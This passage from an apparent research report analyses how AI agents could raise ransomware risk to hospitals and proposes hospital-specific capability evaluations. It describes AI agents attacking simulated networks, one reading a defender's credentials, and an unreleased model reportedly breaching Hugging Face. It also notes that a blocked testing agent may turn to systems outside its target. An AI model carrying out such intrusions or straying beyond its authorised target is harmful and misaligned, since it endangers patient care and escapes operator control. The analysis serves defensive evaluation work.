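| Supplier dependence | The supplier's security, and attackers' labour | More attacks on suppliers and more extortion of their customers | Weak |

AI can help criminals collect passwords and try more of them, though it can hardly improve their odds at a login page that asks only for a password. Among the nine kinds of attack that Murray and colleagues modelled, amateur phishing showed the largest increase in risk from the AI of 2025, because models could already research targets and write emails tailored to them. But some criminals are cautious about letting AI do the whole job, as the Rhysida affiliate was about letting its agent test passwords.

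Patching is different because AI could shorten the time hospitals have to do it. The attackers got into two Irish hospitals through a flaw with a well-publicised patch, and AI would have added little there. WannaCry, however, arrived eight weeks after the NHS's technology body first told trusts to install the patch, so a trust that took four weeks was safe from it. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within days, the same trust is exposed for most of those four weeks. In tests, AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but in November 2026 the NCSC had not yet seen AI-assisted criminals exploit new ones. Patching is probably where AI could make the largest number of adequately defended hospitals vulnerable.

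As the dates in the Irish case suggest, speed and stealth gain an attacker very little at hospitals where nobody responds to alerts, but speed may decide the outcome where staff respond within a day or two. The NCSC describes today's AI attack tools as noisy, which for now helps only the hospitals that act on alerts.

On a flat network, human attackers can reach almost everything, but they need time to do it. In Ireland they took five days to break into seven hospitals. Several AI agents working at once could shorten that time, and Hospital A might then have had no time to warn the HSE. The simulations support this only in part, because they show that one agent can spread through a network of about a dozen machines in hours but don't show that several together could take over a national health service.

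AI could make the loss of backups more likely where an attacker can reach them from the hospital's network. At Waikato, nobody could, so AI would help an attacker there only if it helped them break into the company that holds the copies. The HSE kept some backups online, and the ransomware encrypted part of them. An affiliate who would once have overlooked such backups might now have an agent that finds them, and the victim would then take much longer to recover. The evidence for this is weak because the simulations measured control of machines and networks and did not test whether agents destroyed backups.

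AI would affect recovery plans mainly by increasing the number of victims. PwC found that the HSE depended on outsiders in the first weeks. The army provided structure for the response, and companies did some of the work for free, partly because the attack was a national emergency. The HSE also needed software suppliers to explain some of its applications. If criminals hit ten health services in the same month, the same specialists and suppliers would have to divide their time among them, and companies would be less willing to work for free. A hospital that has rehearsed its recovery would need less outside help.

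A shortage of help also affects some hospitals in a health service more than others. The HSE restored national systems first, so hospitals with non-standard systems and few IT staff of their own waited longer. More attacks at once would probably lengthen the wait most for such hospitals.

Because hospitals depend on suppliers, one break-in can already disrupt hundreds of health organisations. AI could reduce the work of looking for weak suppliers. It could also make it practical to extort each of a supplier's customers separately, which takes a lot of reading and correspondence. At least one gang has already begun to pressure the clients of a company that paid. Coveware's figure of 15% suggests that most victims of data theft would refuse to pay, but extortion could still be worth trying if it took little effort. Hospitals can't see the alerts on a supplier's network, so even a hospital that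 responds quickly has no response window of its own.

### Reconnecting after a less predictable attacker

AI might also make hospitals wait longer before they can safely go back online. This is an inference, because no published review covers a hospital that recovered from an attack by an AI agent.

The reviewers of the Waikato attack thought that a proper assessment of how ransomware criminals usually behave might have allowed an earlier reconnection. Such an assessment is reassuring only if attackers are predictable. If an AI agent changes its methods during an attack, as some did in simulations after antivirus software deleted their files, past cases are less useful for working out where it might have left a way back in. Responders who expect this will want to check more systems more thoroughly before reconnecting them.

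At the HSE, every system had to pass security checks before it could rejoin the network, and PwC found that staff had to develop many of the recovery procedures during the crisis. This suggests that a longer list of checks would delay every system's return, especially where a few specialists did most of the work.

The delay might be small. Ransomware gangs mostly want money, so they have little reason to keep an agent hidden in a network after the ransom note appears. Many criminals may also use the same few models and tools, so their attacks could look alike to investigators who have seen several. The first hospitals attacked this way would have no earlier cases to go by and would probably stay offline longer than later ones.

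## Whether hospitals can strengthen their defences in time

Hospitals can also use AI to defend themselves. A model that can find its way through a network could monitor it for intruders or look for weak points before an attacker does. This helps only if AI defends well under realistic conditions and health services can fix the weaknesses it finds before criminals exploit them.

### AI defenders on simulated networks

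Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose AI agent took over a simulated health-care provider, repeated some of their attacks with a second agent defending the network. They report that attackers succeeded in 41–100% of cases without a defender and 0–55% with one. The attacker in these contests was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

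Tests on two networks, one with six machines and one with 30, each lasted an hour. The researchers either put one agent on a single important machine, put a separate agent on every machine, or gave one agent control of all the machines. On two other, more realistic networks, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the security alerts. The attacker started with little more than a few addresses.

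| Network | Attacker alone | Defender | Attacker against the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six machines | 6 of 6 flags | One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 flags |
| Six machines | 6 of 6 flags | Agents covering every machine | None |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | One agent on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | Agents covering every machine | None |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines |
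| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines |
| Health-care provider and government agency | Control of both | Either model | None |

The range of 0–55% leaves out the weaker defences. An agent guarding one machine barely helped, because the attacker used another machine with the same flaw and still collected 60–70% of the flags. The 55% seems to come from the technology company, where the attacker took over six machines instead of 11. It still gained control of the whole domain, but in 12 hours instead of four. The defender had changed the domain's passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring tools, and the attacker read one of the new passwords in the logs.

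On the 30-machine network, the defenders that stopped the attacker completely did so by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The researchers scored this as full prevention because the attacker captured no flags. In a hospital it would be an outage, because doctors couldn't open patient records. It would still be much better than having the servers encrypted, since technicians could restore the connections without backups or a decryption key.

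The health-care scenario looks more encouraging, because the network lost no machines with either model defending it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and shut the attacker out 16 minutes later, and the attacker made no progress in the next six hours. alias2-mini put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack, but the attacker still failed to take any machines. The researchers credit the strong passwords and login limits that the network already had. Even undefended, the network had held out for about 48 hours, and the attacker controlled only three machines after the first four hours. The defended tests ended when the attacker had stalled, after roughly seven hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for alias2-mini, so a longer attack might have got further.

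The researchers ran each of these pairings only once on the two realistic networks, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also think their results overestimate how well the defenders detect intruders, because the attacking agent set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy.

### What a hospital would have to provide

The strongest argument for AI defenders is that they could do work that hospitals don't have the staff to do. The HSE had about 15 security employees and left alerts on its servers unresolved for most of a week. Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours to notice the attacker at the technology company, and alias2-mini took about 20 minutes. Even an agent that took twice as long as Claude, about four hours, would have given the HSE days to respond in May 2021.

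However, the agent would have needed information and access that the HSE didn't have. The simulated networks had working monitoring on every important machine, and the defender had a full map and administrator passwords throughout. The HSE had no central logs, no complete list of its applications and no authority over the voluntary hospitals on its network. An agent that covered only the HSE's machines would have left other ways in open, much like the one guarding a single server.

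Somebody would also have to decide what the agent may do without asking. Waiting for approval at night would make it much slower, but letting it cut off servers by itself could interrupt care over a false alarm. At the technology company, alias2-mini changed a login setting after four hours, locked itself out of its machine, and could do nothing for the rest of the test. Attackers can also target the defending agent. In one trial, the attacker found the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, on a machine the two agents shared. The researchers then moved them to separate machines.

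Hospitals could instead use an attacking agent to test their own networks. The agent could, for example, find default and reused passwords for the hospital to change. This would be cheap compared with hiring experts for several days. But the agent would need close supervision, because if blocked it may turn to systems outside its target, which in a hospital might include equipment in use on patients.

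Early access to the strongest models would make such tests more valuable. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the strongest models on British tests, so a hospital with early access might have those months to find and close weaknesses before criminals had similar models. Supplying only the model would mostly help hospitals that already have people to run it and act on the results, so a small hospital would get more from a programme that also paid for technicians. Models that run on a hospital's own computers could help where rules or contracts prevent it from sending security data to an outside company. On the two simpler networks, alias2-mini defended as well as Claude Opus 4.6, but its failure at the technology company suggests that hospitals shouldn't yet rely on it alone.

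Most of the organisations in the reviews already knew about serious weaknesses. Advanced had built a second login check but not switched it on, and the HSE's own auditors had reported unsupported servers. Finding more faults would not have helped these organisations much unless they could also fix them faster.

### Repairs in Ireland and New Zealand

Ireland made some changes quickly. Before the attack, an outside company monitored the HSE's antivirus software from 8 am to 6 pm, with staff on call at other times. By September 2022, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the HSE had 24-hour monitoring and a device that scanned all traffic entering or leaving the network. It had also begun recruiting a chief information security officer.

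The larger repairs were much slower. PwC had made 83 main recommendations, which the HSE's board accepted in November 2021. By June 2022 the HSE had fully carried out three. This count understates its progress, because many recommendations had several parts, some overlapped, and nearly finished ones counted as unfinished. But the HSE itself expected many to take years. When the Comptroller and Auditor General recommended replacing unsupported systems, the HSE's chief executive agreed only "in principle" and warned that this would also take years.

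The attack cost the HSE about €51 million in 2021, not counting the voluntary hospitals or most of the staff time. The HSE estimated that the security improvements would cost almost €657 million over seven years, or about €94 million a year. From 2022 it received an extra €43 million a year for IT, less than half the estimated annual cost. These figures are more than four years old, so they can't establish how well protected the HSE is today, but they do give an idea of how long a national health service expects such repairs to take. A seven-year programme that began in 2022 would end in 2029, whereas in 2026 AI models took eight months to go from first completing an attack on a weakly defended test network to beating a hardened one.

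Some of the most useful protection was far cheaper. Before the attack, Ireland's Department of Health had tendered for a monitoring service costing €61,000 for three years. If this was the service that raised the alarm on 13 May 2021, it was good value, because even a mostly unsuccessful attack cost the Department about €648,000 in direct expenses. Beaumont Hospital put its extra costs at €512,000, of which about €233,000 would recur every year.

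Security work also competes with other urgent projects. Beaumont had stopped the ransomware, but in 2022 its main IT priority was a new patient administration system, because the old one was due to stop working at the end of 2025. A hospital can hardly postpone such a replacement to improve its network barriers, although the replacement is a good opportunity to add some.

New Zealand's programme started sooner than Ireland's published plan. Te Whatu Ora (Health New Zealand) describes a national cybersecurity programme that began in late 2021, within months of the Waikato attack, with just over NZ$75 million. It appointed national and regional security officers, planned practice attacks and bought technology to shield old systems it couldn't yet replace. Shielding is a sensible compromise for scanners and laboratory machines, because a hospital can restrict what reaches them without waiting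 for the manufacturer to update them. But the national security operations centre was still in its "formative stages" when Te Whatu Ora published InPhySec's review, more than a year after the attack.

The theft from Manage My Health in December 2025 exposed a gap in these reforms, because better monitoring of Te Whatu Ora's own network could not have detected an intruder in an outside company's application. The theft bypassed hospitals, so it is a poor test of whether the programme protected them, but it does suggest that a health service can improve its own security for four years and remain exposed through a supplier.

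### Laws that are still on the way

Binding rules could force slow organisations to act, and could reach suppliers that hospitals can't inspect. The most detailed new American rules, published in January 2025, are still a proposal. They would update the Security Rule, the part of the US health privacy law HIPAA that sets out how health organisations must protect electronic patient data. The new requirements would include multi-factor authentication, encryption and divided networks. The existing rule has changed little since 2003, apart from amendments in 2013, according to *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) by the EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health records.

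The government had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) reported that the date had moved to July 2027 and that the rule was now a "long-term action". LeadingAge, an American association of providers of care for older people, says agencies use this label for rules they do not expect to act on within 12 months. The rule was delayed even though, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026), the Change Healthcare attack had renewed pressure for an update.

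Most of the new requirements would apply 180 days after the rule took effect, so even if the government keeps to its new date, hospitals would not have to comply before about January 2028. The EHR Association wants at least 18 months for the harder requirements, which would mean 2029. Criminals could have open-weight models as strong as today's leading models well before either date.

The industry's objections are partly fair. The regulator estimated that an annual compliance audit would take two hours, which is hard to believe for any hospital. The EHR Association calculated that one software developer would need more than 12,700 hours to comply, though its members have an interest in a high figure. Its stronger objection is that requiring multi-factor authentication on every piece of technology could mean replacing equipment that doesn't support it. But attackers got in through remote logins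 and administrator accounts at Change Healthcare and in Ontario. A rule could require multi-factor authentication on these within months and allow longer for equipment on the wards.

Voluntary guidance has stalled too. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) reports that 405(d), the federal programme for health cybersecurity guidance, has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main guides in 2023. Those guides therefore predate AI agents that can carry out most of an intrusion. Their basic advice may still be sound, but any advice on how quickly to patch or respond probably needs revision.

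Britain is closer to passing its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament. It would require technology providers to tell customers about significant incidents in more cases than they do now. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government added an amendment in October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, ADS, a trade body for the defence and security industries, expects the law to come into force in phases, with many measures needing further legislation.

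Prompt notice from a supplier could help a hospital disconnect before an attack spreads to its own network. Such notice would not have kept Advanced's customers online in 2022, because Advanced found the intruders only when the ransomware was already running. To help those customers, a law would have had to require suppliers to have basic protections, and someone would have had to check that they did.

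The European Union's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers hospitals and many IT suppliers. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline. Organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, so this requirement does little where nobody is looking for intruders. The European Commission's separate, non-binding action plan for hospitals, from January 2025, proposed a support centre at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

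Requirements also have to be applied to the systems that organisations overlook. UnitedHealth's policy already required the login check that the Change Healthcare portal lacked, so a law requiring the same check would have changed little unless regulators or auditors had tested the portals.

### Defences that don't need a quick reaction

Laws and large repairs will take years, so hospitals have to choose what to do first. In making that choice, it helps to separate defences that are already in place when an attack begins from those that need someone to notice the attack and act.

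| Measure | Does someone have to react in time? | Main weakness | Cost to clinical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | No | Attackers can trick users into approving a login | Slower logins, and some staff have no suitable device |
| Network barriers | Not to slow an attacker, but often to stop one | Stolen accounts may have permission to cross | Broken links between systems that share results |
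| Offline backups | No | No protection against data theft | Little, apart from the time to test them |
| Practised downtime | No, staff use it once systems fail | No protection for the systems or data | Training time and slower work during drills |
| Automatic blocking | No, if switched on | Attackers may find a way round it | Possible interruption of legitimate software |
| Monitoring and incident response | Yes | The attack may finish first | Cancelled care if staff disconnect over a false alarm |

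Of the first four, only practised downtime is fully effective whatever the attacker's skill, though backups that nobody can reach from the network nearly are. Better attackers can get past login checks and barriers, but the British government's hardened test network still held up GPT-6.2 Astra for a median of 15.4 hours. That delay is very useful to a hospital if someone is on duty to respond, but it helps little if nobody reads the alerts over a weekend.

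Monitoring is therefore still worth buying, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it alone. Automatic blocking, which saved most machines at Ireland's Department of Health, works at one in the morning without anyone having to respond.

Security measures vary a lot in how much they disrupt care, and even the same measure can vary depending on where it is used. A second login check on remote access affects doctors working from home and outside technicians, but on every ward computer it affects nurses who may log in dozens of times in a shift. If the check is too slow, staff will leave computers logged in or share accounts, which weakens the protection. Requiring it first for remote access and administrators would close attackers' most common way in with little disruption to care.

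Network barriers need more planning because, as Waikato found, clinical staff rely on connections that the IT team may not know about. A hospital that divides its network without asking clinicians what they use could cause some of the disruption it is trying to prevent. A hospital can start by separating the backups and the administrators' tools, which few clinical tasks depend on, and then work through the wards one service at a time.

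Hospitals should set up offline backups and practise working without their computer systems early on, because both still help when every other defence has failed. Drills take nurses and doctors away from patients for an hour or an afternoon, and working on paper carries its own risks, so hospitals have to schedule drills carefully and keep extra staff at hand. The practice matters most in the first days of an attack, before technicians can restore much.

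## How capability evaluations should model attacks on hospitals

AI companies decide how tightly to guard a new model partly through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. In cybersecurity, the strictest precautions depend mainly on whether a model can break into well-defended systems. Many hospitals are poorly defended, so a model could endanger them well before it reaches that level.

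### From test scores to thresholds

A capability threshold is an ability that a model might develop and that would require the company to take certain precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards.

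These decisions rest partly on test scores. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. That was sensible because scores had almost tripled in three months, and waiting for a clear result might have left no time to prepare.

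Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can take a broad goal, then plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026 it said that its next system, Astra, might have reached Critical, and that the company was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

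A company can reasonably base its strictest precautions on tests against hardened targets, but those tests are a poor guide to the danger for hospitals. Most of the organisations in the incident reviews were not hardened, and criminals could attack others like them with a model well below the Critical threshold. A new model could also make such attacks cheaper and more common without being better at beating strong defences, and a test that used only hardened targets would miss that change.

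Google DeepMind has its own set of levels, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on the misuse of models for cyberattacks. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner. A tracked level would suit attacks on ordinary hospitals better than one meant for the most severe threats. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its assessments go beyond early-warning tests and include an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a similar decision, along with risk tiers for cyber offence.

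Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires an estimate of the harm, which a test score doesn't provide. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticise the companies' frameworks for measuring only what models can do. They point to aviation, where American rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. To set a comparable limit for AI, a company or regulator would have to estimate how often a model would contribute to harm and how bad the harm would be.

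The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to start from detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It also advises them to look for bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful help. Two research teams have published much more detailed methods for doing this.

### The expensive stages of an attack

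Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, 2025) think the main danger is that AI will greatly reduce the time, money or expertise needed for the demanding stages of an attack. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

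To choose the basket, the team studied more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of real incidents. It chose seven types of attack, one of which is malware, including ransomware. The attempts are good evidence of what attackers want from AI, such as research on known flaws or help with writing scripts. They are much weaker evidence of danger, because an attempt may have failed or saved the attacker only a few minutes.

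Ten security experts at Google then estimated how many working days it would take to repeat 13 damaging attacks, including WannaCry and the 2021 attack on Ireland's HSE. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

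| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the malicious software | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling it from outside | 3 | 6% |
| Installing it | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much an attacker can save at any one stage. If AI made preparing the tools free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If AI also made studying the target free, that budget would pay for about 2.2 times as many. These figures are rough because the 13 attacks range from ransomware to state espionage.

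Ransomware affiliates probably face different bottlenecks from Google's imagined expert. They rent their ransomware and often buy access to their targets, so they may already avoid much of the work that takes the most effort. A hospital version of the survey should describe an affiliate who already has a rented kit and a working password, and respondents should estimate how many hours each later stage takes.

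Measuring the time and money an attacker needs is useful for hospitals because it can reveal gains from AI that success rates don't show. If attackers already succeed nine times in ten at some stage, AI can barely raise that figure, but it might cut the work from three days to an hour. However, these measures are a poor guide to how a defender will respond. In Ireland, the same attackers presumably spent similar resources on each victim, but they encrypted the systems of organisations that misjudged their alerts and largely failed against two that took their alerts seriously.

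Rodriguez and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. That model is now far out of date, but it did much better on tasks such as evading detection (40%) than on exploiting flaws (6%), the focus of most earlier evaluations. Hospitals that depend on alerts have good reason to want more tests of evasion.

### Multiplying the stages

Murray and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, estimate harm directly. As explained earlier, their models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the harm per success. They break the chance of success down further by stage:

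P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage *n* | stage *n* − 1)

The vertical bar means "given that the attacker has completed". The probabilities are conditional because the stages are connected. An attacker who gets past the first defences is probably facing a weaker organisation than average, and so has a better chance at the next stage. Multiplying each stage's average success rate across all attempts would miss this.

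The researchers' most detailed model covers ransomware attacks on firms with about 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, they estimate that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running malicious software and a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges. Six later stages each have a 65% to 90% chance of success. The chance of completing all nine stages is only 6.4%. If ten groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, the expected harm is about $102 million a year.

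The team then asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change these figures, and nine agreed. Each estimated how the model's factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test task. They made their estimates alone, then again after a group discussion. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software.

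The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 and the other factors have no such limit. Some experts argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a ransomware group to accept you, which AI would not change. Others expected AI to save affiliates a lot of technical work, but wondered whether gangs would want the attention that many more attacks would bring. The experts were therefore least certain about the factors that matter most to weak hospitals, where attackers already succeed most of the time.

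The simulated experts described earlier produced the estimates for all nine kinds of attack in the study, and one human specialist checked those estimates for implausible values. The AI of 2025 raised the expected harm in every case except ransomware against large firms and espionage by the most capable states. The agreement among the other seven is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because one language model produced all the estimates and its five simulated experts probably shared the same errors.

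The estimates are also very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller firms by attackers using 2025 AI, the simulated experts' range was about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year, which is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. For attackers using an AI system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges overlap so much that the totals are of little use for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

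The model scores behind these estimates are old too. The study based its "current" AI on a model that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and a system that solved 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. It notes that the latest models had already exceeded the second figure. The estimates for AI that solves every task probably better reflect the models of late 2026.

None of the nine models describes a hospital. The study groups health care with banks and technology companies as "financially attractive and data-rich" targets and measures all harm in dollars. It acknowledges that attacks can cost lives and that it leaves out how defenders would adapt. The method of multiplying factors is still useful for hospitals, but evaluators need different targets and a different measure of harm.

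### Several kinds of hospital

The reviews describe organisations that failed, or held out, for different reasons. An evaluation could represent them with at least five defender profiles.

| Profile | Closest case | What the simulation should include |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that nobody follows up | Ireland's HSE | A flat network, shared logins and little monitoring at night |
| Ordinary security but a quick response | Hospital A in Ireland | Some missing patches, and staff who call for help within a day |
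| Safe backups but unpractised recovery | Waikato | Copies that attackers can't reach, and no list of the systems each ward needs |
| A shared supplier | Advanced | Many hospitals that lose a service when one network fails |
| Hardened hospital | None in the reviews | Strong barriers, automatic blocking and staff on duty at all hours |

Simulating one typical hospital can give badly misleading results, though it takes less work than simulating several. In the earlier three-stage example, attackers have a 0.9 chance of success at each stage against the weak hospital and 0.3 against the hardened one. Against a hospital with average defences, their chance would be 0.6 at each stage, and they would complete all three stages 22% of the time. The average across the two hospitals is 38%, because attackers succeed 73% of the time against the weak one.

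Evaluators should therefore publish a result for each profile. A health service could then weight the results by how many of its hospitals fit each profile. Nobody has published those numbers, but authorities could estimate them by assessing hospitals, as the NHS's technology body had done at 88 trusts before WannaCry.

### Alerts that may go unread

Most simulated networks have had either no defender or one that is always paying attention. Real hospitals fall between the two. A better simulation would include the time it takes someone to notice an alert, understand it and act. The hospital stops the attack if:

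time of first usable alert + delay before anyone acts + time needed to contain the attack < time when encryption starts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first alert comes two hours after the break-in and that staff need three hours to cut the attacker off. If the attack takes 16 hours, staff can leave the alert unread for almost 11 hours and still stop it. If a newer model takes eight hours, they have less than three. If the attack takes four hours, even staff who respond at once will be too late. Against an undefended network, all three attackers would have a 100% success rate.

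Evaluators could use the same run to test different response delays. They could record when each alert appeared and when the attacker was ready to encrypt, then work out which hospitals would have responded in time. They should also include a hospital that never responds. But a recording can't show how the attacker would react to being noticed, so some runs need live defenders. Some of the networks built by Liu and colleagues already include a simulated operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour, and evaluators could vary how long that operator takes to react.

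Defenders may also read an alert and misunderstand it. Hospital C in Ireland noticed the attack in time but accepted its supplier's false reassurance. A simulation should mix the important alerts with many routine ones and allow the defender to misjudge them. Otherwise it would have the same hindsight bias as a reviewer who already knows which alert mattered.

Tests also need to run for long enough. A test that stops after an hour counts an attack that would have succeeded in five hours as a failure, even though few of the hospitals in the reviews could have responded that quickly. Liu and colleagues gave the AI systems matched step budgets, but step counts don't show whether an attack would finish before a hospital responded. Evaluators should report how long each successful run took as well as the median, because a hospital that needs 12 hours to respond is exposed to any attack that finishes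 sooner, even if the median is 15 hours.

### Many targets at once

A test with one agent and one network can't measure how many hospitals a gang could attack. That number matters because saved labour is the best-supported benefit of AI to criminals, and the experts disagreed most about the number of attempts and attackers.

A suitable test would give one person a fixed period, such as a working week, to attack 20 varied, simulated health organisations. The evaluators would count how many organisations lost services and how many hours of human attention each one took. The set should include hardened hospitals and others that are not worth the effort, because attackers have to choose when to give up on a target. It should also include a supplier, and a successful attack on it should count as an outage at every hospital that depends on it.

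This would replace some of the guesswork about attempts with a measurement. The result would be an upper limit on how many attacks the saved labour could add, because the participants, unlike criminals, would not have to launder money or worry about arrest.

### People with and without AI

To measure AI uplift directly, evaluators have to compare people who use AI with people who don't. Murray and colleagues say that controlled studies of this kind would be ideal, but that they are expensive, can't cover future models and would be impossible to run with the most capable state hackers.

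Ransomware affiliates are more practical to study, because professional testers and security students can stand in for them. Evaluators could randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI system and give both groups the ordinary tools that affiliates already use. If the comparison group lacked those tools, evaluators would credit AI with help that criminals can already rent.

Success rates would be a poor measure at the weaker hospitals, where attacks may already succeed most of the time. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 60%, but about 194 in each group to detect a rise from 90% to 97%. Elapsed time and hours of work should show differences with fewer people, since both can keep falling after the success rate stops rising.

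Such studies take months to organise, and by the time they finish, criminals may have better models. Evaluators could run a small human study once or twice a year and use cheaper tests of agents in between. The human study would show how much an improvement in the agents' scores tends to help real people.

### Counting days of lost care

Hospitals suffer most from what they can no longer do, so evaluators could estimate days of lost care, even though control of a network is easier to measure. The simulation would show which systems the attackers disabled and whether the backups survived. A separate recovery model, based on the reviews, would then estimate how long each clinical service would be down. It should count services rather than servers, because at Waikato technicians had recovered many servers before the wards got anything back.

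This measure would also count outages that defenders cause, as the AI defenders did in the earlier test when they made every server unreachable.

The three-stage example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how the factors combine. Suppose AI raises the number of serious attempts on each hospital from 0.2 to 0.6 a year, and a successful attack causes an outage of 60 days at the weak hospital and 10 days at the hardened one.

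Expected outage days per year = attempts per year × chance of success × days per outage

| | Weak hospital, before AI | Weak hospital, with AI | Hardened hospital, before AI | Hardened hospital, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 0.73 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.216 |
| Days per outage | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected outage days per year | 8.7 | 36 | 0.05 | 1.3 |

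The expected outage grows about fourfold at the weak hospital, which loses 27 more days a year, and 24-fold at the hardened hospital, which loses little more than one extra day. The chance of success rises by fairly similar absolute amounts, 0.27 and 0.19. The weak hospital's problem becomes much larger when the number of attempts and the length of the outage are included.

The reasons for the increase also differ between the two hospitals. At the weak hospital, the expected outage would rise to 26 days if AI only tripled the number of attempts, and to 12 days if it only made attackers perfectly skilled. At the hardened hospital, greater skill adds more than extra attempts do. An evaluation that tests only skill on a hardened network therefore measures the main danger to the hospitals that are already safest.

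The weak hospital's total also depends little on how skilled AI makes the attackers, and far more on whether attempts double or triple. Under the alternative assumption used earlier, in which AI multiplies the attackers' odds at each stage by the same factor, their chance of success is 0.91 instead of 1, and the expected outage is 33 days instead of 36.

Better defences would make a larger difference than AI does. Against AI-assisted attackers, the hardened hospital still has fewer expected outage days than the weak hospital had before AI. Even if the weak hospital could not keep anyone out, cutting its recovery time from 60 days to 20 would reduce its expected outage from 36 days to 12. In a health service with ten weak hospitals and 90 hardened ones, the weak ones would account for about three-quarters of the lost days.

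The example assumes that attackers try both hospitals equally often, although they might give up on the hardened one. It also implies that the weak hospital would suffer a 60-day outage every 20 months, but few hospitals would leave their security unchanged after the first. The 36 days a year is best understood as the rate for hospitals that have not yet improved their security.

Evaluators should report the number of outages as well as their total length. The evidence on deaths concerns patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, so six ten-day outages might kill more people than one 60-day outage.

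A company could in principle set a threshold in these units, such as a maximum increase in outage days across a standard set of hospitals, but an exact limit would be hard to defend with uncertainty as wide as in the SaferAI study. The estimates would be more useful for comparing precautions. For example, if blocking criminals' accounts would prevent half of the extra attempts, the weak hospital's expected outage would fall from 36 days to 24. The company could then weigh that reduction against the burden on legitimate users.

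### Objections to realistic hospital tests

Capable models soon beat every weak target. Once every model scores 100%, evaluators can't use the score to distinguish a new model from an old one, so they need hardened networks to track the growth of skill. On weak networks they should measure time, cost, human attention and the number of hospitals disrupted, all of which can keep changing after the success rate reaches 100%.

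A threshold based on weak hospitals would have to measure how much a model increases harm over some baseline, because nearly every capable model could help someone attack such a hospital, and many criminals could do it without AI. Using the latest rival model as the baseline would be a mistake, because each company could release a slightly more dangerous model and call the increase small. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using a world without AI as their baseline, though that baseline gets harder to estimate as AI becomes a normal part of crime.

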